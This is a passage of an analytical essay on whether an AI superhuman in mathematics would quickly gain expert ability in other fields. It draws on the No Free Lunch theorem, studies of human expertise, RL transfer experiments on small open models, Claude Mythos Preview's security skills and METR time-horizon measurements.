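They are right about real brains, but this does little to settle whether an AI that excels in one field would quickly become capable in others. Law, physics and biology are all fields humans can learn, and a system can master them without solving every computable problem. If human fields make up only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, they may even have more in common than people tend to think. That would help an AI extend its abilities, although belonging to the same small set of problems doesn't guarantee that moving between fields is easy.

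### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as the result that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem has several versions. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives one for learning to classify. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible labels, and suppose that every way of assigning labels to inputs is equally likely to be the correct one. An algorithm sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the others. Its expected error rate on those others is

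(|Y| − 1) / |Y|,

where |Y| is the number of labels. This holds for any algorithm and any choice of training inputs.

With two labels, the error rate is always one half. For example, four contracts that are each either valid or invalid have 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers. After a student has seen the answers for three contracts, two equally likely sets remain, one with the fourth contract valid and one with it invalid. Twenty years of legal experience would not help, because the theorem's assumption means that the known answers carry no information about the unknown one.

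*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd to assume, in real-world situations, that all observations are equally possible. A court that has enforced a contract clause many times, for example, will probably enforce it again.

Assuming that all possible problems are equally likely is strange, because an average over them is almost entirely an average over noise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a string with a simple pattern has low complexity. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by such a program. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the built-in biases of neural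 networks suit that structure well.

Another form of the theorem is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on averages. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) explains that every learner fails at some tasks on which other learners succeed. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that a perfectly universal learner is impossible. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the tasks a given learner fails include law or biology. They could be artificial sequences that nobody will ever need to predict.

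This leaves open how much structure mathematics shares with any particular field. A learner can benefit from the world having patterns and still find that the patterns in proofs help little with contracts.

### Specialists with limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues' more practical argument is that resources are limited. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, whereas a specialist can use all its energy on one task. Tasks can also compete for the same parameters, so that training on one harms another. They see the same trade-off in nature, where an organism that can live in many environments seldom has the ideal traits for any of them. They doubt that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry could match a specialist at either task.

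This is a good reason to expect the best system in a field to be a specialist, but a system could lose to a specialised AI in every field and still be at expert level in most of them. The number of cognitive fields is also finite, and developers can increase their budgets. Evidence from past systems is mixed. AlphaFold was a major success for specialisation, while OpenAI's general model o3 outscored the company's own specialist model in contest programming.

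Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a single system might keep up with the specialists if it developed specialised parts and sent each problem to the right ones. Some large models already route their inputs to different subsets of parameters. A system that reached expert level across most fields this way would still be broadly capable, even though its parts were specialised.

They also don't oppose widening AI's abilities as a goal. They want researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Because they judge a system by how quickly it learns, one that met this standard could become capable in new fields very fast. They disagree with people like Hassabis mainly about whether "general" is the right word and whether one architecture can handle every task.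 They favour a variety of models that learn from unlabelled data, including world models, which predict how a situation will develop and can be used for planning.

### Human experts and human test scores

The best evidence for Hanson's side comes from research on human expertise. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, argues that experts mostly rely on large collections of specific patterns and rarely on deep principles that work everywhere. One of his examples is an experiment by Gick and Holyoak (1980). Participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting up his army and sending small groups along different roads. They then had to find a way to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

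Without a hint, only 3 of 15 people found the solution in one version, and 35–43% did in another. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another. Most of those who failed without a hint had read the idea they needed but didn't notice that it applied. In a 1991 study of arithmetic problems, Novick and Holyoak told students exactly which numbers in an old problem corresponded to those in a new one, and still only 50–68% solved the new problem.

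Experts have similar trouble. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters lose most of their advantage at remembering positions when the pieces are placed randomly. When researchers changed the rules of bridge arbitrarily, stronger players had more difficulty adapting. Kilov suggests that AGI might be an "archipelago of experts", a vast collection of specialised abilities that are only weakly linked. He accepts that real transfer happens, as when physicists use the same inverse-square law for gravity and electricity, but thinks it is unusual.

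Most of these studies measure how well people perform a new task immediately, so they provide little evidence about how fast people can retrain. A neurologist who misreads a heart case today might still retrain as a cardiologist much faster than a layperson could. Retraining speed matters more here than initial failure because widening allows about a year for further training.

The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet used meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, to examine whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises produce far transfer, meaning improvement in abilities only loosely related to the training. The average benefits were small, and they fell to around zero when the comparison group had also taken up a new activity.

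Forecasting offers some evidence for a more general skill. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes the Good Judgement Project, a contest to predict world events. Its best participants, called superforecasters, beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, even though the superforecasters had no special expertise on most of the questions. After a year, their error score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for other participants, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. One of their main techniques was to list what would have to happen for each answer to be correct, which works for questions about missile tests as well as elections. These results show transfer between topics within forecasting, but they don't show that forecasting makes anyone better at other fields, such as chemistry.

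Scores on mental tests seem to support the idea that intelligence is one general ability. People who do well at vocabulary tend to do well at arithmetic, memory and spatial puzzles too. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a single general factor, g, which typically accounts for about 40–50% of the variation in scores on a broad set of tests.

Hanson has pointed out that separate abilities could also produce this pattern if each task uses many of them. Suppose a brain has 100 parts whose quality varies independently. Each test uses 30 of them, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of those parts' quality. Any two tests will share 9 parts on average, so their scores will have a correlation of about 9/30, or 0.3. Across ten such tests, a single factor would account for about 37% of the variation, even though no part contributes to every test. We therefore can't tell from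 the existence of g whether the brain has one general mechanism.

The correlations are also compatible with the lack of far transfer. They describe differences between people, whereas training studies measure how practice changes a person. Someone who learns quickly will probably end up with both a large vocabulary and good arithmetic, but memorising words won't improve anyone's arithmetic. A brilliant mathematician might become a competent lawyer unusually fast because she was already a quick learner, and her years of mathematics might have contributed very little.

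The same distinction applies to AI models, even when their scores on different benchmarks rise together. A larger model with better pretraining may beat a smaller one at mathematics, law and biology, but that is not evidence that extra training in mathematics improves a model's performance in law. If a company makes an AI superhuman at mathematics by building a better general learner, the AI's abilities in other fields should improve too. If the company does it mainly by adding mathematical training, the evidence from humans suggests that the benefits in other fields would be small.

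However, that evidence is a fairly weak guide to machines. A chess course for schoolchildren lasts only months and makes small changes to a brain that already knows how to do a lot. Reinforcement learning can train a model on more problems than a person could attempt in a lifetime. That might lead to much more transfer, or the model might adapt so closely to its training tasks that it gets worse at others.

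An AI would probably need feedback to become expert in a field whether intelligence is one general ability or many separately learned skills. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports a comparison of professions in which mathematicians, physicists and weather forecasters developed real expertise, while court judges, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers often didn't. The successful professions tend to have stable tasks and quick, clear feedback. A model with a general ability to learn would still lack feedback on its legal judgements if nobody could tell whether they were good.

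Developers have an advantage over psychologists because they can take two identical copies of a model, train one on mathematics, and then compare both in every other field.

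## Does training in one field improve performance in others?

Since mid-2025, several research groups have run this comparison on fairly small models whose parameters anyone can download. Training on mathematics usually improves a model's programming and often helps with science questions. There is much less evidence that it helps with law, medicine or logic puzzles, and it can make a model worse at following instructions. Models therefore seem to apply their training to other fields more than people do after a chess course, but the results depend heavily on the model and on how researchers test it.

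### Mathematics training and everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that do well at mathematics. They sorted their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and health-care exams) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

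Their Transferability Index compares a model's gains outside mathematics with its gains in mathematics. For each test, the relative gain is (new score − old score) / old score. If ΔR is the average relative gain across a group of tests, then

index = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics).

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% and its other reasoning scores rise by 10%, its index is 20. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics but got worse elsewhere.

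The training method mattered more than the model's size or family. Nine of the models had learned by imitating written solutions, mostly through distillation. All nine got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, although eight improved at other reasoning tasks. Of the six models trained with reinforcement learning, five improved at both kinds of task.

These models differ in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by distillation from a larger Qwen model's correct solutions.

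| Test (scores in %) | Before | After RL | After distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HEAD-QA, health-care exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
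| HaluEval, spotting false statements | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two copies learned about the same amount of mathematics, but distillation harmed performance in other fields far more. This is probably because RL pushes a model towards its own best attempts, which requires little change. Huan and colleagues asked both copies to write a resignation email and counted the words (or pieces of words) that the original model would have ranked differently. There were 14 for the RL copy and 158 for the distilled one, which used "Wait" and "Hmm", picked up from worked mathematics, while planning the email.

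The RL copy's index for other reasoning was about 80, but about 87% of the summed gain comes from one test, ACPBench. Without it, the index would be about 15. ACPBench counts for so much because dividing by the old score gives more weight to tests on which the model started badly. The starting ACPBench score of 10.7 is also suspicious, because a later study measured 54.3 for the same base model. The base model may have produced many correct answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

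### Which fields help each other

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on 3,000 problems from a different field. The fields were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which here means predicting what a short program will output or working out what its input was. They then repeated the experiment with the 32-billion-parameter version.

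The model got better at mathematics, programming and science when it trained on other fields, but it improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it practised on them directly. The larger model showed nearly the same pattern. Another copy, trained on all 18,000 problems at once, did about as well in each field as the copy trained only on that field, and sometimes better, so combining the six fields did little harm to performance in any of them.

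Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the pattern. Pretraining data includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice may be enough to bring that knowledge out. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of each field the data contained. Difficulty could also explain some of the results. Within mathematics and programming, training in other fields raised scores most on the easier tests and hardly at all on the tests with the lowest starting scores.

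Their logic results include a failure of transfer on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which other researchers had trained with RL mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, but only 0.5% on the puzzles. Guru-32B, which Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six fields, scored 34.9% on AIME and 45.2% on the puzzles. Some of the gap on the puzzles may exist because Guru had practised the required answer format. Even so, the result should surprise anyone who expects mathematical ability to bring general deductive ability with it, because these puzzles require only deduction.

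Training on harder problems can also reduce transfer. When the same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mostly difficult mathematics instead of a mix, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, fell 9.2 points to 73.1%. Its score fell on one of the two table tests and rose on the other. This was a single comparison on a small model, but it is relevant to the theorem prover, whose developers would presumably have trained it on very difficult mathematics.

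*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers law and medicine, which the evidence above does not. It compared 18 open models before and after RL training, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning" (law, finance, medicine and fact-checking). On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others.

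Individual models varied widely around those averages. One gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it, while another gained about 25 points in its field and 24 outside it. Eight of the 18 got worse in their own field. The developers had also used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from one of the three groups. None improved significantly overall outside its own group. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, because its decline on the knowledge tests outweighed its improvement in programming.

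Hu and colleagues conclude that training carries over between fields that call for similar reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, but not from these to law or medicine. One exception in their results was a Llama model from Meta, which gained a small but statistically significant 1.4 points outside mathematics after the same mathematics training.

Their evidence on law and medicine is also weaker than it looks. The copy trained on knowledge questions got worse at the knowledge tests and better at mathematics, which is strange if the tests measure what the training taught. Hu and colleagues also report that one finance model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.26% to 1.28%. Random guessing should score about 33%, because each question has three possible answers (yes, no and maybe). The models were probably giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read, so the drop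 is little evidence of what happened to their medical knowledge.

These experiments suggest that physics and programming are the fields where the theorem prover is most likely to improve. They don't show convincingly whether it would improve at law.

### The same training, opposite results

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a separate team gave two models the same mathematics training. One was again Qwen3-14B-Base, and the other was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both practised on 48,000 problems that Huan and colleagues had collected. In each of 200 training steps, each model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million attempts in total.

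| Test (scores in %) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests, programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench, planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse, calling other software | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
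| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Some of those changes are tiny, but on six of the tests both scores moved by more than two points. Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests and Gemma on only four. Mathematics training helped one model with planning and hurt the other, so there may be no general answer to whether it helps with planning.

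The model family may not be the only cause of the difference. Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model had only been pretrained and had more room to improve at things like answering in the right form. Gemma also learned much less mathematics from the same problems, so it had less to transfer.

Even the results for Qwen don't repeat reliably. Two groups trained the same base model on nearly the same problems with the same RL algorithm. Huan and colleagues' model improved slightly at following instructions and by 5 points at spotting false statements, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues' model got worse at both, by 6.6 and 6.7 points. The groups trained for different numbers of steps (140 and 200) and probably differed in details of testing. If such differences can turn a gain into a loss, a change of a few points in a single experiment is only weak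 evidence about transfer.

Some of the losses reflect how the model responds more than what it knows. One ToolUse question asked for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen model made one correct request to a database and stopped. After mathematics training, it made the same request but then kept going, making up the rest of the exchange and repeating the request, and the scoring program marked it wrong. A developer could probably fix that quickly with a little training on this kind of task. Other losses look more serious. In one HaluEval item, the trained model accepted the claim that one magazine was older than another, even though dates given with the question suggested the opposite.

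### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results with a simple mathematical model, in which an AI answers a question in two stages. It first picks a strategy from a fixed list, such as searching through every case or simplifying the problem with algebra. Then it carries that strategy out. If z is a strategy and y an answer, the probability of producing both for a question x is

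P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

RL can change either factor, but the theory of transfer mainly concerns the first. When a strategy earns rewards on mathematics problems, the AI becomes more likely to use it on those problems and on other questions it represents in a similar way.

Suppose we want to know what mathematics training does to a legal question. For each strategy z, add up the training problems on which it works, counting a problem more heavily the more the AI's internal representation of it overlaps with that of the legal question. Call the total s(z), the strategy's support. If P₀ is the probability before training, the long-run probability after training is approximately proportional to

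P₀(z) × exp(s(z) / β).

Here β is the strength of a penalty that discourages the AI from drifting away from its original behaviour. When β is small, small differences in support greatly change how often the AI uses each strategy. With β = 0.1, a strategy with one unit less support than the leading strategy has its odds against the leader divided by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. As β approaches zero, only the strategies with the most support remain in use, and their proportions relative to one another stay the same as before training.

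For example, suppose that before training, a model uses strategies A, B and C on a new kind of task with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B get equal support from training, and C gets less. Training therefore eliminates C and divides its probability between A and B in proportion to their original probabilities. A rises to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and B to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

| Strategies that solve the task | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
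| --- | --- | --- |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| A or B | 0.8 | 1 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| C only | 0.2 | 0 |

Training can make a model better at some tasks and worse, even hopeless, at others. A theorem prover, for example, might have three ways to approach a question: breaking it into small deductive steps, testing special cases, or finding the most similar past case and comparing the facts. Training on mathematics reinforces the first two. If the model then approaches a contract dispute the way it approaches a theorem, it could do worse than before, even though it has forgotten no law. If it represents legal questions as completely unlike mathematics, the training won't affect how well it answers them.

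The exact numbers in this toy case depend on strong assumptions. A and B have to tie exactly. If A had slightly more support, B would disappear too, and the success rate on the task that B or C can solve would fall to 0 instead of 0.375. The penalty has to be vanishingly small but not zero, and training has to run until the probabilities settle. The model can't invent new strategies and has to carry out each one exactly as well as before, and a suitable strategy always has to produce the right answer.

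The assumption about execution is probably the least realistic. Suppose the model gets the right answer 60% of the time when it uses A, and mathematics training raises that to 90% because the model makes fewer mistakes in carrying A out. Its success on the first task would then rise from 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.56, and most of that gain would come from better execution. The penalty is also a problem, because both Huan and colleagues and Cheng, Hao and colleagues switched it off in their RL runs. Without it, the theory predicts a harsher outcome, in which training keeps only the successful strategies that were most likely at the start.

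There is some direct evidence that RL changes how a model chooses strategies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after training, and had another AI model describe and group the strategies. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the model used three methods before training and the same method in all 16 answers afterward.

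The theory can accommodate opposite results for Qwen and Gemma, because the two models may differ in their initial preferences and in which tasks they represent as similar. But nobody measured those similarities beforehand and used them to predict which tests would improve. Until someone does, the theory is a good explanation of how training could raise or lower performance on other tasks, but not much help in predicting which will happen.

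### New ability, or better use of an old one?

If RL only changes how often a model uses strategies it already had, then training on mathematics can bring out legal ability the model gained in pretraining but can't create new legal ability. Researchers usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@N, the share of problems it solves at least once in N tries. If a model's chance of solving a problem on one try is p, its chance of solving it at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so a 1% chance on one try becomes a 63% chance over 100 tries. If a base model catches up with its RL-trained version when both get enough attempts, the training probably made existing ability more reliable.

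Cheng, Huang and colleagues found roughly this on AIME 2024. Training raised Qwen's first-try success rate from 16% to 33%, but with 1,024 tries the original model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%. The second difference could easily be luck, because it comes from only two of the 30 problems, and the original model solved one of them three times in 1,024 tries and the other once.

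BoxNet, a planning task, showed the opposite pattern. Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries. Cheng, Hao and colleagues similarly found that their trained models could solve zebra puzzles that the original models couldn't. They take this as a sign that RL can teach new skills in fields that pretraining covered poorly, but warn that the result depends on settings such as how much randomness the model uses when it writes.

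Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out that rising Pass@N doesn't prove that a model has learned a new strategy. The model may already have had a suitable strategy but used it too rarely for it to appear in the sampled answers. In their comparison of strategies, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But a method that the original model uses in 2% of its answers would be missing from a set of 16 about 72% of the time.

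Training can also cause losses as large as its gains. On one programming problem, the original Qwen model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming together, it failed all 1,024 because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, it went from no successes to 74, and both changes are much too large to be due to chance.

For the question of widening, I think the distinction matters less than the amount of attention it gets would suggest. 

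A client needs a good legal argument on the first try, whether it comes from a new skill or from one that had been dormant since pretraining. Law has no equivalent of Lean to pick out the good attempts, so a model that writes one excellent brief in every thousand is of little use, and training that made excellent briefs common would be a gain in breadth. But if RL mostly redistributes existing strategies, transfer will stop once the model reliably uses the best of what it learned in pretraining. That may be well below expert level in fields where experts write little down.

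### Do small models predict the frontier?

The models in the controlled experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and none of them is close to superhuman at anything. Qwen scored 33% on AIME 2024, which is far below the level needed to prove new theorems. The training runs also lasted only a few hundred steps.

The limited evidence so far doesn't show that larger models transfer more between fields, though they might, because they may represent what different fields have in common more accurately. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the fields they trained on, without a matching gain elsewhere. In one of their runs, the gap between the trained field and the others also widened as training went on, before levelling off. A model that had practised mathematics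 for far longer might therefore have a wider gap. But the evidence stops at 32 billion parameters, so it can't rule out a change at much larger scales.

Extrapolating training results is difficult even over a short range. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores during the first 200 training steps and used them to predict its scores up to step 350, by which point training had used nearly twice as much computing power. The predictions worked well for mathematics and less well for programming and planning. Predicting the results of a frontier developer's training run would require extrapolating further in almost every respect.

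Frontier developers also rarely train on one field alone. They can mix in law, biology and instruction-following, which should prevent many of the losses in these experiments, though the resources required depend on the field. The small-model results are therefore a poor forecast of what commercial models will be like. They are still relevant, because if a company needs to include legal training to make its model good at law, the model's breadth came from direct training and not from transfer.

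### Claude Mythos Preview's security skills

The most important claim of transfer in a leading AI model comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company said that the computer-security skills of its model Claude Mythos Preview, such as finding weaknesses in software, came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work through a long task without help). If so, the model became very strong in a valuable field as a by-product of improving at other things.

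The AI researcher Beren Millidge has proposed instead that the skills came from direct training. If so, Mythos Preview would be a much more ordinary case of a model getting good at a field because its developer trained it in that field.

Both explanations are plausible. Security work depends heavily on reading code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess, so it is very similar to programming. The small-model experiments suggest that transfer works best between closely related fields like these. But security is also well suited to RL, because a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded, and a developer would have good reasons to train for it, including defence.

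The two explanations may also differ less than they appear to, because "direct training" is vague. A developer could train a model on thousands of tasks that involve finding and fixing bugs, label them all as programming, and sincerely say that security was not the target, even though the model had practised a large part of security work. Including an unusual amount of writing about security in the pretraining data could matter in the same way.

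Both explanations predict high scores on security tests, so such scores can't show which is right. The most useful thing Anthropic could disclose is the result of training a second copy from the same starting point without any task that involves finding or exploiting a weakness, whatever the task's label. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the full training raised a security score from 20 to 70. If the second copy reached 60, about 80% of the gain would have come from other training, and Anthropic would be mostly right. If it reached only 30, other training would account for about 20% of the gain, and Millidge would be mostly right.

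That experiment would be expensive, but Anthropic could help at less expense by publishing how much of the model's RL involved security-related tasks, with enough examples for outsiders to check how the tasks were classified. It could also publish security and coding scores from several points during training. If both scores rose steadily before training included any security tasks, that would suggest the security gains came from general improvement. A sudden jump in the security score alone, just after those tasks were added, would suggest the gains came from direct training.

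Even if Anthropic's explanation were confirmed, we still wouldn't know whether the theorem prover would become capable in law. Confirming it would show that a frontier model can pick up a neighbouring field without much practice in it, which is more than the small-model experiments have established. But coding, reasoning and autonomy are already a broad set of skills, and security is closely related to coding. Contract law and laboratory biology are much further from mathematics than security is from code.

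## How uneven are current systems, and are their weak fields catching up?

A general model that is superhuman in mathematics could become capable in most other fields fairly soon if its abilities there were already close behind and improving quickly, even if its mathematical training did not make it better at law or biology. Current models are improving quickly in their weak fields, but there is little evidence that those fields are catching up with the strong ones.

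### Measuring ability in working time

Test scores are hard to compare across fields, since 60% on a mathematics exam and 60% on a set of legal tasks may be very different achievements. One solution is to measure tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%.

The best-known measurements appear in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page run by a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks, times them, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

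ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. An agent with a one-hour horizon would therefore succeed on about 65% of half-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

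The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. It also hides a lot of variation within a field. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a time horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4. METR's chart ends in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added that model, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

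### METR's comparison across fields

METR's own tasks mostly involve software, machine learning or computer security. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng used public scores on nine existing benchmarks to extend the measure to other fields.

Many of the benchmarks lacked good data on how long tasks took people, so Kwa and Cheng estimated the times. For one set of contest mathematics problems, Kwa timed himself on 28 questions. For programming puzzles, he used the typical times he remembered from preparing for job interviews, which were 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. For OSWorld, in which an agent operates ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen, Kwa and Cheng divided the lengths of human demonstrations by 0.7236, because people had completed only 72.36% of the tasks.

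Many leaderboards also publish only an overall percentage, and one number cannot determine both h and β, so Kwa and Cheng assumed that β was 0.6, as on METR's software tasks, and solved for the horizon that would produce the published score. For Tesla's driving software, they multiplied the average time between driver interventions by ln 2, about 0.69, because a car that fails at a constant rate has a 50% chance of lasting the resulting time.

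In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. Video questions had no usable horizon because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

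Models may have been weak at computer use partly because they clicked inaccurately. In OSWorld, mouse-click errors appeared in more than 75% of the sampled failures, often after the agent had made a sound plan. But models also had very short time horizons on WebArena, which lets them read a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicking probably doesn't fully explain the weakness.

These horizons describe models from early 2025 and are now far out of date. There has been no comparable update to the size of the gap, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a survey from November 2026, still cites the 40- to 100-fold difference. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so some fields could trail software by a factor of a thousand or more.

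### Turning a gap into a delay

If two fields' horizons double at the same rate, the weaker field reaches any given horizon later by

lag = log₂(ratio of the horizons) × doubling time.

A 100-fold gap is about 6.64 doublings, so the weak field trails by about 27 months if each doubling takes 4 months, and by about 47 months if each takes 7.

| Gap in horizon | Lag if horizons double every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
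| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40-fold | 16 months | 21 months | 37 months |
| 100-fold | 20 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000-fold | 30 months | 40 months | 70 months |

METR originally estimated that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly accelerating to every four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 89 days, or about three months, for the period since 2024.

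If both horizons grow at the same rate, the weak field stays 27 months behind, even after both have grown a thousandfold. To catch up, the weak field has to grow faster. If its horizon doubled every 3 months and the strong field's every 4, the ratio between them would halve once a year, and a 100-fold gap would still take more than six years to close. If the weak field's horizon doubled every 2 months, the gap would close in about 27 months.

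A weak field can also fall further behind. Tesla's software took 20 months to double its horizon. In that time, the horizon in a field that doubled every 4 months would have grown 32-fold, so the ratio between the two horizons would have grown by a factor of 16.

Widening counts as fast if the weak field reaches expert level within about a year of the strong field becoming superhuman. This can happen even if the lag between them stays constant, but only if the strong field takes long enough to go from expert to superhuman. Suppose law trails mathematics by 27 months and expert level requires the same horizon in both. If mathematics took 18 months to go from expert to superhuman, law would reach expert level 9 months later, which would count as fast. If mathematics took 6 months, law would reach expert level 21 months later, which would be too slow to count.

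It is unclear whether time horizons tend to grow faster in weak fields. One reader of *Cross-domain time horizon*, Kwa's preliminary version of the comparison, noticed that horizons had mostly grown faster in fields where they started out shorter. METR was more cautious in the final version. It had much data on only one field with a short horizon, computer use, so it couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate.

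Equal multiples of a horizon may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, fitting a curve that allowed difficulty to rise faster at some task lengths than at others. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If difficulty also barely rises over some range of computer-use tasks, the horizon there could jump with little underlying progress. It could also stall where difficulty rises steeply, so the lags in the table are only rough guides.

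### Fields where longer tasks are not much harder

Time horizons are less useful outside software. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work rated the answers. When tasks were ten times as long, the success rate fell only from 60% to about 53%.

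When success depends so little on task length, a big gap in horizon can mean a small gap in ability. Suppose two models have horizons that differ by a factor of 100, and both attempt tasks on which the better one succeeds half the time. The weaker model would succeed about 2% of the time with METR's slope of 0.6, but about 37% of the time with the much flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found. A hundredfold gap in horizon could therefore mean that the weaker model is nearly useless or only moderately worse.

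Growth rates have the same problem. In this study, the horizon of the best models doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's estimates. But success on tasks of a given length rose by only about 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

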